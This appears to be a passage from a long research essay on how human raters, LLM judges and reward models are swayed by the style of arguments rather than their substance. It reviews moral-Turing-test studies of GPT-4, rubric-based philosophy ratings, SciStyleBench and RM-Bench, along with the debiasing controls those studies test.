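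Comparing only arguments for the same conclusion, as with the two on organ donation, helps if a supporter adds, say, 2 points out of 10 to any argument on her side, because her ranking of the two doesn't change. But her opinion may also make her read less critically. Suppose the long argument should lose 4 points for its false step, but she likes the conclusion so much that she takes off only 1. Its score is then 3 points too high, and comparing it with another argument on the same side doesn't correct that. An opponent of the policy might judge that step better, though he might also be too hard on the terse argument. A mixed panel seems wise, as does asking raters for their own view, so that the researcher can compare the two groups.

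There is some evidence that careful raters can set their opinions aside. Cooper and colleagues report that raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct could still largely agree about how strong the critique was. The raters had more trouble with intuition pumps, which are examples designed to draw out the reader's sense of a case.

In one such case, the position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's at birth, it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and the gap remained large after discussion. The researchers admit that their own intuitions affected ratings like these, and that people's intuitions are often closely tied to the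 conclusions they accept. They found that intuitions caused much less disagreement than differences in how raters interpreted a text, but note that other raters might have produced different results.

### A rubric for philosophical arguments

A rubric replaces "which is better?" with a list of narrower questions. In the dataset from Cooper's group, each item pairs a position with a critique of it, and raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The topics include ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Of the 442 positions, 168 come from books and 108 from magazines, blogs or online forums.

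| Scale | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
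| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The first two scales, centrality and strength, have precise meanings. Suppose X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and a position argues that Z follows from either, which gives Z a 75% chance. Showing that X is false would lower that chance to 50%, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. A strength of 0.6 means that someone who had found X convincing should become 60% less confident of it. Multiplying the two gives 0.2, the share of the whole position that the critique refutes.

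Belief bias is one reason to phrase strength this way. Raters imagine someone who began by accepting the claims and estimate how far the critique ought to move that person, rather than how far it moved the raters themselves.

The rubric also settles in advance what several kinds of presentation are worth:

- Saying "X is wrong" in place of "X may be wrong" doesn't make a critique stronger if the reasons are the same, though it can lower correctness.
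- An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", earns no strength.
- Wordiness doesn't count as dead weight. Remarks about nothing but the tone of the position usually do.
- A dense proof can get full marks for clarity if its meaning is exact.

Suppose one critic of the long argument for presumed consent writes, "People who would agree if asked have not yet agreed," and another writes, "The author uses loaded language and sounds far too sure of himself." Both remarks are fair, but only the first gives a reason to doubt the argument. Under these rules, the second would get a strength of zero and a lot of dead weight.

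The overall score leaves more room for presentation. Raters start from strength multiplied by centrality and then adjust. Good writing and insight might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation buried in unclear, rambling and mistaken prose might get only 0.5. This is a compromise with the second view, because presentation counts but the rubric gives a rough guide to how much. Anyone who disagrees can use the other scores instead.

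Rating this way is slow. A short position and critique take 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so the dataset's 1,458 ratings would take about 120 to 365 hours even if every item were short. At 5 minutes each, the 137,113 votes in the French study would take more than 11,000 hours. LLM judges would save time, but they were less accurate. On 209 critiques that two of the researchers both rated, the second researcher's scores differed from the first's by an average of 0.139, on a measure that combines the scales. Scores from GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models they tested, differed from the first researcher's by 0.208.

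### What discussion can settle

When raters' scores for a critique were far apart, they talked it through, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a new score while the original stayed on record. To test this process, four people rated 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours in meetings, and for some time in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only because of a point about the argument, never just because others disagreed.

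Individual raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. This slightly overstates the final agreement, because the average includes each rater's own scores. Rechecking also helped. The main rater rechecked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. A second look may help nearly as much as a meeting, and it is much easier to arrange.

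Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text, or from different ideas about how much detail a refutation needs. Some were about what a rater may assume. For example, one position compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone in particular. Many people find that view plausible at first, but it faces well-known objections, and the raters did not always agree on how much these should count against the critique.

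The team treated most large disagreements as resolved once no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, which is a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement this loose is enough to identify a hopeless critique, but not to rank two decent ones.

### Do raters keep the scores apart?

A rubric with separate scores helps only if raters judge each quality separately. They may form one impression and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. The raters in Cooper's group also couldn't fully separate strength from centrality, but for a different reason. If a critique shows that a voting system fails some unimportant test, one rater may call it a strong attack on a minor point and another a weak attack on the system as a whole. Both ratings are reasonable, so the researchers compare only the product of the two scores.

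Ocampo and colleagues asked LLM judges to compare arguments separately on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. In the simplest prompt, the judge decided which text was "logically", "rhetorically" or "dialectically" stronger, and only that word changed between the three questions. Another prompt broke each quality down into narrower questions, such as whether the premises are sufficient. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the human choices on 53.0% of pairs for logic, 52.8% for rhetoric and 53.0% for dialectic. The more detailed questions made almost no difference.

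The researchers conclude that the three qualities were about equally hard to judge. But a judge with a single overall impression, which it gave as the answer to all three questions, could produce the same figures if the human answers also resembled one another. They raise a similar possibility themselves. A model might call an argument logical because it sounds confident, and no prompt told the judges to ignore the other qualities. (Whether such an instruction helps is a question for direct experiments.)

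The agreement was also weaker than it looks. A judge that always answered "A" would have matched the human choice on 48.3% of the logic pairs. Llama-70B, the best of the 12 judges, had a kappa of 0.493 for logic, only slightly above the 0.442 for always answering "A". Even random answers scored 0.288, where about 0 would be expected.

It would be more informative to know how often the same judge picks the same text for both logic and rhetoric. Even that would be hard to interpret, because clear thinkers may also write well. The surest way to detect a halo effect is to change one quality of a text, hold the others fixed, and see which scores change.

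The typed essays in Russell and Tao's second study come close to such a test. Typing an essay makes its mechanical errors more visible but does not change its ideas. If markers had kept the two scales apart, scores for English conventions should have fallen and scores for topic development should have stayed about the same. Topic development fell by 9% and conventions by 7%. Correcting the spelling brought the conventions score back to the level of the handwritten essays, but recovered less than half of the loss in topic development. The markers had a rubric that separated ideas from mechanics and described every score, and the typeface still affected their judgment of the ideas. Among the four markers with extra training, topic development differed by only 0.05 points between the two formats.

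## Do AI moral answers win blinded ratings because of their style?

Raters often prefer a language model's moral answers when they don't know who wrote them. The models may give better reasons, or raters may just like their style. The dispute centres on an experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

The test adapts a proposal that Allen, Varner and Zinser made in 2000. In their Moral Turing Test, a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral discourse from a person's. A machine could fail that test by being noticeably better than people, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral.

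### Ten pairs of answers

Aharoni's team asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral offences, such as holding a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. The other five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters picked the best student answer for each act. The team used GPT-4's first answer to each of the same questions, so the selection favoured the students.

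Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed the attention checks. They saw each pair side by side without labels and answered ten questions about it, choosing one text or "no preference". The researchers had not mentioned AI, and when they asked afterwards who had written the texts, only seven participants named a machine, so the blinding worked.

The table shows how many more of the ten pairs the average participant awarded to GPT-4 than to the students.

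| Question | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs |
|---|---|
| Which author is more intelligent? | 2.96 |
| Which is more rational? | 2.40 |
| Which response do you agree with more? | 2.10 |
| Which is more trustworthy? | 1.54 |
| Which is more virtuous? | 1.17 |
| Which is fairer? | 1.12 |
| Which is the better person? | 1.08 |

On compassion, emotion and bias there was no reliable difference. The lead was larger for the moral offences than for the breaches of convention.

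Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64). But this statistic reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4, and a consistent preference can be small. The median overall lead was 1.4 pairs out of ten. Even on agreement, the lead was 2.10, or about six wins to four if nobody chose "no preference". Everyone rated the same ten pairs, so the significance tests suggest that other Americans would prefer GPT-4 on these pairs, but not that GPT-4 would win on ten different ones.

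In the second part, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one text in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of them were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% for the texts about an act of arson to 82% for those about trying on a shirt in a shop. The team had expected participants to do no better than chance.

### Did the researchers match the answers for length?

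The study controlled for style only in part. GPT-4's first drafts were much longer than the students' answers, so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. Its answers then averaged 405 characters, 25% longer than the students' average of 324. The researchers didn't match the lengths more closely because they wanted to keep GPT-4's natural way of writing, but they varied the line spacing to make the difference less visible. They also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

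At least one student answer was 560 characters, longer than anything GPT-4 wrote, so GPT-4 didn't always have the advantage of length. An analyst could in principle use such pairs to estimate the effect of length, as Arena does, but ten pairs are far too few to separate length from the other differences between the answers.

The researchers did not adjust the tone or vocabulary of the texts. When participants later selected the ways the two kinds of text had differed, 70% chose word choice and 70% chose length, while only 40% chose the variety of reasons. But they answered after learning that one author was a computer, so they may have been describing signs of machine writing rather than the features that had led them to rate one text higher.

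The two answers about the robbery at gunpoint show how hard it is to separate style from reasons. The student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man", that the act had affected the victim "immensely" whether or not he fired, and that he had robbed "a hard-working person" to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber was threatening the victim's life by force, violating a "right to safety and personal autonomy", and that spending the money on drugs "perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm".

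The student gives at least as many reasons as GPT-4 but invents the detail that the victim worked hard. GPT-4's answer is more formal, and its remark about a cycle is a stock phrase that a plain rewrite would shorten to "continues his addiction". But the rewrite would keep the right to safety, because that is a reason. A rater who preferred GPT-4's answer here could have been responding to its formality, its appeal to the right to safety, or the student's mistake.

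### The response in *Scientific Reports*

In November 2025 the journal that had published the experiment carried a critical response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). According to its title, raters thought GPT-4 morally superior because of how it wrote. The abstract doesn't support this claim, since it summarises the original experiment without naming a stylistic feature, a way of measuring one, or a new result.

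Any feature that is more common in GPT-4's answers will correlate with winning on these pairs, whether or not raters care about it, so finding one would not be enough to support the claim that style explains the wins. For example, if GPT-4 uses "additionally" more often than the students do, the word will predict wins even if no rater noticed it. Asking raters to score each text's formality wouldn't settle the question either, just as scores for assertiveness didn't settle it in Hosking's study.

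If someone reworded the same answers without changing their reasons and GPT-4's lead shrank, that would show that style causes some of the lead. Saying that style "drives" the lead would also require measuring how much it shrank, since style might explain a tenth of the lead or all of it.

Aharoni and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They wrote that style and content may be hard to separate even in theory, because readers use word choice to work out what a message means and therefore how good it is. They asked for a repeat of the experiment with responses closer in length, or one in which people and models expressed their moral responses as illustrations instead of words.

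### Stronger opponents and other tasks

Another worry about the experiment is that students in an introductory course are weak opponents. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a newspaper ethicist instead. An expert opponent makes the comparison harder for the model but does not remove style from it, because a columnist's prose and a chatbot's differ in tone and structure as well as in reasons. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of LLMs is "way better" than the average person's, but ratings of perceived expertise can't establish that.

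Models also win on other moral tasks. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and three models proposed ways out of 100 dilemmas that offered only two options. The human proposals won 29.3% of the overall comparisons for compromises and 23.7% for proposals that reframed the problem. For the reframing proposals, the gap varied by criterion, with human proposals winning 43.0% of comparisons on feasibility but only 21.0% on how well they reframed the dilemma. If the judges had simply liked the models' prose, we might expect a more uniform gap.

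*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reports a similar preference when the texts are very short. Respondents in 14 languages read summaries of five stories and, in over 2,100 comparisons, chose between two morals for a story. They consistently preferred the models' morals to those written by people. A moral is normally about a sentence long, which leaves little room for padding or formatting, though fluent wording could still help. Respondents also strongly preferred morals that belonged to the story in question, so content mattered too.

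### What happens when raters suspect a machine

Aharoni's participants rated the answers without suspecting that a machine had written any. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) studied raters who knew that a machine might have written some of them. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two old GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Then 153 other people guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and indicated whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and davinci-002, and 71% of the time when they came from people and davinci-003.

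| Type of scenario | Agreement by true source | Agreement by believed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | People ahead (0.58) | People ahead (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma, such as diverting a trolley | No reliable difference | People ahead (0.31) |
| Personal dilemma, such as pushing a man off a footbridge | Models ahead (0.49) | People ahead (0.50) |

The numbers are differences in standard deviations. In personal dilemmas, raters agreed more with the models' answers than with people's, but they also agreed more with answers they believed a person had written.

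Garcia and colleagues interpret the last column as a bias against AI. But they didn't randomly assign what raters believed about the source, so raters may instead have disliked an answer and then concluded that a machine wrote it. In their study, raters tended to think people had written the justifications they found acceptable, which fits this explanation. Labeling some copies of a text "written by a person" and others "written by an AI" would separate the two explanations.

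The models' lead in personal dilemmas may also have little to do with how they argued. Garcia's measure averages agreement with the verdict and with the justification. Only davinci-003's lead was statistically reliable, and that model was less willing than people to endorse sacrificing someone in these dilemmas. A rater who would never push the man off the footbridge would agree with a verdict against pushing him, even if the model defended it badly.

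Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted who raters thought the author was, but were not themselves associated with agreement. Garcia and colleagues suggest that such features affect agreement by changing raters' guesses about the source. If so, style would lower agreement with a model's answers by revealing that a machine wrote them, rather than raising it through polish. Aharoni's participants did not suspect a machine, so they would have had no reason to agree less.

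The abstract also lists words such as "lives" and "save" among the cues that influenced raters, who tended to disagree with answers that used cost-benefit reasoning. But an argument for sacrificing one person to save five is hard to make without those words, so subtracting their effect as style would be over-control.

### An advantage that disappeared on new cases

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments that make a purely stylistic explanation harder to believe. In each, six models and members of the public responded to 12 short moral stories using the same form. They listed up to five morally relevant features, with a weight for each and the reasons it mattered, then gave a recommended action and any further information needed. The form prevented large differences in structure, though not in wording or length. Raters then compared pairs of responses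 whose authors were both described as "participants".

The stories in the first experiment came from published datasets. For the second, Kilov and colleagues used unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language, and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one story, a volunteer named Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. It has recently rained, a train goes by, and there are boxes on the floor. The three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan rejects the home for the cat, and the question is what else, if anything, he should do.

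The table converts the reported Bradley–Terry coefficients into each model's expected win rate against the public's response when raters judged which response best identified the morally relevant features.

| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
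| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

Across all five questions in the first experiment, the models did significantly better than the public in 13 of 30 comparisons and never significantly worse. In the second experiment, they did significantly worse in five comparisons, and only Gemini did better, on identifying what further information was needed.

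Claude had won slightly more than half its comparisons before, but it lost most of them on the new stories. If raters had simply liked the way models write, the models should have kept their lead, because they presumably wrote in much the same way. Perhaps raters could easily check a list of relevant features against a short story, so they noticed when a well-written answer missed one.

But other things changed between the experiments. New members of the public wrote the human responses, and if they were more careful than the first group, every model would look worse. Most raters lived in the United States or Canada in the first experiment and in the United Kingdom in the second. The published stories may also have been in the models' training data, as Kilov and colleagues point out. GPT-4o edited the new stories and was then tested on them, which might have helped it.

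The human responses weren't typical either. In both experiments, when several were good enough, the researchers chose the one with the "most extensive and persuasive" justifications. This gave the models stronger competition, but it also meant the human texts were selected partly for qualities that may sway raters.

Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment, but raters didn't prefer their responses to the public's on any of the five questions. Either the philosophers' reasoning was no better on everyday cases, or it was better and lay raters didn't recognise this, or something about how the philosophers wrote made raters like their responses less. Kilov and colleagues list stylistic differences between models and people as a limitation, and suggest having LLMs rephrase the human responses or people rephrase the LLM responses.

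### What a rewritten test would add

*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) comes close to such a test for advice on well-being. It starts with popular Reddit replies to 25 posts and with GPT-4o's own replies. A language model edited both kinds, either alone or with an expert. Raters judged the human replies edited by the model alone best overall, followed by GPT-4o's replies edited the same way. When they considered long-term benefit instead, GPT-4o's edited replies ranked ahead of the human ones.

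The editing changed more than the wording. The human replies averaged 113 words before editing and 317 after the model edited them without an expert's help, so the model almost certainly added advice. The human replies it edited with an expert's help averaged only 120 words and ranked last on both questions. The ranking may reflect length, extra content or a model's phrasing, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

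A cruder way to change style is to make the machine's text look human. *The Moral Turing Test*, the 2024 preprint of Garcia's study, describes prompting a model to write shorter answers with typos. That may hide the source, but the essay experiments showed that spelling mistakes lower marks for content, so it replaces one difference in presentation with another.

A better version of Aharoni's experiment would swap the two answers' styles. Suppose GPT-4's reasons add *c* to its log-odds of winning and its style adds *s*. Its log-odds in the original pairs are then *c* + *s*. If a model restates GPT-4's reasons in the students' style, and the students' reasons in GPT-4's style, the log-odds that GPT-4's reasons win become *c* − *s*. Adding the two results and halving gives *c*, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives *s*.

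With invented numbers:

- GPT-4's reasons win 60% of the original comparisons, which is 0.405 in log-odds.
- They win 52% after the exchange, which is 0.080.
- Then *c* = (0.405 + 0.080)/2 = 0.24 and *s* = (0.405 − 0.080)/2 = 0.16.

About 60% of the lead would be due to the reasons and 40% to the style. This split assumes that the two advantages add up, which a third version of the pairs can check. If both texts are rewritten in a neutral register, *s* drops out, and GPT-4's reasons should win about 56% of the time. A result well away from 56% would mean that style and reasons interact or that the rewriter changed some of the reasons. To avoid the problem with single rewrites, the texts in the "original" pairs should also be rewrites, each in its own author's style.

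If GPT-4 kept its lead after all of this, raters would have preferred its reasons, but those reasons might still be unsound. Hardly anyone disputes the verdict in most of Aharoni's scenarios, so raters were choosing between two explanations of something they already believed. Researchers could test whether raters can tell a good explanation from a bad one by using pairs in which one explanation contains a deliberate reasoning error.

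The repeat would also need many more than ten pairs. Aharoni's team had a pool of answers from 68 students and used only the best one for each act. Using several answers per act, not selected for quality, would let researchers estimate how much GPT-4's lead depends on which student's answer it is compared with.

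## How much of the error do the controls remove?

A researcher who plants an error in one of two texts knows in advance which text is better, and so can count a rater's mistakes without answering the question the texts discuss. By also varying the polish of both texts, the researcher can measure how many of those mistakes come from presentation and how many a control removes. Most such tests use scientific ideas or factual answers, which are easier to spoil on purpose than moral arguments.

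### Six hundred scientific ideas in fifteen versions

Some automated research systems use LLM judges to decide which ideas deserve an experiment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested whether such judges respond to the science or to how an idea is presented. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, presents 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences in 15 versions each. The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the rewriting.

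| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Controls | The original; a paraphrase; a plain version without rhetoric |
| Style only | Verbose; grand narrative; overconfident; stressing novelty; stressing applications |
| Substance | Hollow (keeps the pitch but loses its support); flawed (has a logical weakness); enriched (has more substance) |
| Mixed | Hollow with grand claims of novelty; flawed and overconfident; enriched and verbose; a grand narrative that stresses both novelty and applications |

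The judges scored each version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this with no background reading, with abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the field, and with abstracts of 50 papers retrieved for that idea. Ji and colleagues turned the scores into three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is how far scores move when only the presentation changes, so lower is better.
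- The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the better idea scores higher. The pairs are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed.
- The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain prose outscores a worse idea in persuasive packaging.

The team tried three controls. In one, they instructed the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. In the other two, they attached a note to each text that named its style, estimated how far it was from neutral prose and warned the judge what not to reward. A strong LLM wrote the notes for one of these controls, and a small model the team had trained for this, the "style detector", wrote them for the other. The table shows averages across four general-purpose judges and the three reading conditions.

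| Control | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from a strong LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from the trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The instruction helped little on average, but its effect varied widely between judges. Qwen3.5-27B's win rate on adversarial pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.77, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 0.90 to 0.77. A warning about style may be of little use to a judge that can't tell which parts of a text are style. Similarly, in the essay research, markers who were asked to score content still marked down untidy scripts, and practice on paired copies worked better than the instruction.

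The published uncertainties for these rates are too small. Ji and colleagues report a standard error of 0.002499 for a rate of 0.51. That number is exactly 0.51 × 0.49 / 100, which is the variance of a proportion measured on 100 pairs. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.05. Each judge's rate in each condition therefore seems to be based on about 100 pairs, although the benchmark has 9,000 texts per condition. A rate based on so few pairs could easily be off by five points or more. The detector's gains are much too large to be chance, but the instruction's gain of 1.7 points on adversarial pairs could well be chance.

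### Did the rewriting leave the science alone?

The style index assumes that rewriting an idea keeps its scientific substance. To check this, two annotators compared source ideas with rewrites meant to change only the style. The paper's text reports that 93.1% of 320 pairs kept the substance, but its results table reports 92.5% of 240 pairs. The table lists 40 pairs for each of six versions and omits the versions that stress novelty or applications. Another 40 pairs for each of those two would account for the difference in the number of pairs, but Ji and colleagues don't explain it.

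Both totals suggest that most of the rewrites were sound, though the most heavily packaged ones did worst. Only 87.5% of the texts with a grand narrative and claims about both novelty and applications kept the substance of the source, and the annotators thought that 82.5% matched its quality. A judge is therefore sometimes right to score such a text differently from the original.

The audit doesn't include the hollow and flawed versions, and the other two measures depend on those being worse.

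### What the three measures count

For a version *p*, the style index is the average size of this difference, where *J* is the judge's score:

(*J*(*p*) − *J*(plain)) − (*J*(paraphrase) − *J*(plain))

The plain text's score cancels, leaving *J*(*p*) − *J*(paraphrase). The plain version therefore has no effect on the result, although Ji and colleagues describe it as the neutral reference. Suppose a judge gives the plain version 6 and both the paraphrase and the verbose version 7. The judge has awarded a point for something other than the science, but its index is 0.

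The index also counts every change in score as bias, including random variation and deserved changes. Clarity, one of the five scores, ought to change when the presentation does. It moved the most, by 1.185 points, compared with 0.702 for feasibility. People who count clear writing as part of quality could accept some of the change in clarity, but the change in feasibility is harder to defend, because describing an idea more grandly doesn't make it more feasible.

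For the other two measures, the better idea must score strictly higher, so a tie counts as an error. A judge that scores the better idea higher in 50 pairs out of 100, scores the worse one higher in 10, and ties the other 40 has a rate of 0.50, the same as a judge that picks the worse idea half the time. Ji and colleagues don't report ties separately, so the rate of 0.504 doesn't show that the judges were guessing, and a control could raise it just by breaking ties.

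A judge that gives every text the same score gets a perfect style index of 0. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, came close, with an index of 0.078 on the fixed pool of abstracts, but it got none of the pairs right on either of the other measures. Ji and colleagues call this "score collapse" and warn against reading the index alone.

The detector's small improvement in the index, from 0.566 to 0.501, comes from one weak judge, Llama-3.1-8B. For the other three general-purpose judges, the average index rose from 0.429 to 0.460. The detector made these judges better at choosing between ideas but didn't make their scores steadier when only the style changed.

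### Applying the yardstick to the scientific ideas

The adversarial pairs, in which the worse text is more polished, give two of the yardstick's three error rates. E_raw, the error rate without the detector's notes, is 44.6%, and E_ctrl, the error rate with them, is 10.1%. The detector therefore removed 34.5 percentage points of error, or about three quarters of it.

Including Llama-3.1-8B inflates this figure too, because its error rate on the adversarial pairs fell from 88% without the notes to 6% with them. For the other three judges, the error rate fell from 30.0% to 11.6%, a reduction of 61%.

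To find out how many of the errors came from presentation, we need E_same, the error rate for equally polished texts. The nearest figure is the 49.6% error rate on the substance pairs, but we can't use it to isolate the effect of presentation because the two sets of pairs aren't equally hard. An enriched idea may be difficult to tell from an ordinary one, and the hollow versions keep some of their pitch. Taken literally, the figure would mean that persuasive packaging caused no errors, since it is higher than E_raw.

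The figure does show that judges make many mistakes on pairs without the heaviest packaging. Their difficulty recognizing substance is a separate problem, and subtracting the effect of style wouldn't fix it.

Oddly, the detector also halved the errors on these pairs, from 49.6% to 24.1%. Its notes may have made the judges read the content more carefully. A less welcome possibility is that the detector learned to recognise how DeepSeek-V3 writes a hollow or flawed idea, and that the judges could tell from its notes which idea was the worse one. The training used 2,000 pairs, and Ji and colleagues don't describe holding back any ideas or kinds of rewriting for the test. A trial on ideas spoiled by people, or by a different model, would help show which explanation is right.

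With notes from the strong LLM, Qwen3.5-4B failed in another way. It won every adversarial pair in all three conditions, but its rate on the substance pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its style index doubled from 0.64 to 1.28. It seems to have moved towards always choosing the plainer text, the rule that can game E_ctrl.

### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had already found a way to match the pairs in *RM-Bench*, a test of reward models. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers. For general questions, it planted factual errors in its own correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and programming, it answered each question many times, and the researchers used automatic checks to pick a right and a wrong answer. For safety questions, the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one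 that only sounds alarming.

GPT-4o then put every answer into three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings, lists and other formatting. With three styles for the right answer and three for the wrong one, each question gives nine comparisons. They fall into three groups:

- In Easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
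- In Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The score barely fell, to 4.47, when "entanglement" replaced "superposition", and it rose to 4.66 when the wrong sentence was also padded with a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics".

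The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward, was right in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. E_raw, the error rate on Hard comparisons, is therefore 53.4%, and E_same, the error rate on Normal comparisons of the same questions, is 25.3%. Presentation accounts for the difference of 28.1 points, a little over half of the errors on Hard comparisons. On Hard comparisons in mathematics, the model was right only 28.4% of the time.

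The effect isn't purely stylistic, though, because the short answers are summaries. For general questions, they average about 40 tokens, compared with 350 or more for the detailed ones. A model that prefers a detailed answer with one error to a correct summary may be giving credit for the detailed answer's other information.

### What happens when researchers correct the reward models

More recently, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used RM-Bench to test a way of removing the bias from six existing reward models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into distinct features. They fed each model 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, found the ten features that responded to formatting most strongly and consistently, and switched those off. For comparison, they also tried a cruder method, which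 subtracts the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how each pair of answers in the training data affected a reward model's performance on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. Then they gave more weight to pairs that would improve the Hard results and worsen the Easy ones, and trained the model again. A second version of their method set separate targets for each subject.

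The table shows the error rates, in per cent, before and after each control, calculated from the published accuracies. The last column gives the share of the error due to presentation that each control removed.

| Control | Hard | Normal | Easy | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, features switched off | 53.8 → 46.5 | 25.9 → 26.9 | 11.9 → 17.0 | 26% |
| Sun and colleagues, crude subtraction | 53.8 → 39.2 | 25.9 → 47.9 | 11.9 → 58.3 | 52% |
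| Wang and colleagues, three targets | 57.6 → 43.4 | 29.4 → 30.9 | 12.4 → 26.4 | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, targets by subject | 57.6 → 47.4 | 29.4 → 28.8 | 12.4 → 18.0 | 36% |

Crude subtraction has the highest share in the last column, but it left the models little better than guessing on Normal comparisons and wrong on most of the Easy ones. It removed their ability to recognise good answers along with their preference for formatting, which is an extreme case of over-control.

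The other three controls hardly changed the Normal results, so they left the models' judgment of content mostly intact. The extra errors on Easy comparisons are not a concern, because the models had been getting some of those right for the wrong reason. If style had no effect, the error rates on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons would be about the same. The three-target version came closest to this, reducing the gap between Hard and Easy from 45 points to 17.

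That result may be a little overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench, the same benchmark they tested on. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with targets by subject.

The method of Sun and colleagues had the harder task because its features respond to formatting, while the Hard comparisons also differ in length. It therefore could not remove some of the remaining error. They also ran a small test of tone, which is more relevant to moral arguments. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and then applying the method's kind of intervention raised it to 66.0%.

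Better training data has reduced errors more than any of these repairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on preference data filtered on a large scale. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made errors in 29.9% of Hard comparisons and 14.3% of Normal ones. Presentation therefore accounts for 15.6 points, compared with 28.1 for the best model of 2024, and errors unrelated to style have also nearly halved. Reward models can evidently learn to resist these styles better, at least when the answers contain a checkable mistake.

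Few other benchmarks would show this, because few vary style and correctness independently. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes several common benchmarks and mentions interference from length and formatting only for RM-Bench. JudgeBench, for example, labels its pairs by objective correctness but doesn't set style against correctness.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested six reward models before and after paraphrasing the answers they compared, and accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. The two answers in each pair already had similar wording, so rewriting had little bias to remove. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how well rewriting would work on a pair such as the two arguments for presumed consent.

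### How far the results carry over to moral arguments

The planted faults in RM-Bench are mostly false facts, failed calculations and broken programs. The fault in the long argument for presumed consent is a bad inference, from what people would say to what they have agreed to. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can find a fault more like this one. An LLM replaced one step in the middle of correct solutions to mathematical problems with a plausible step that doesn't follow, written in the same style. The judges found the bad step in 81% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of edit.

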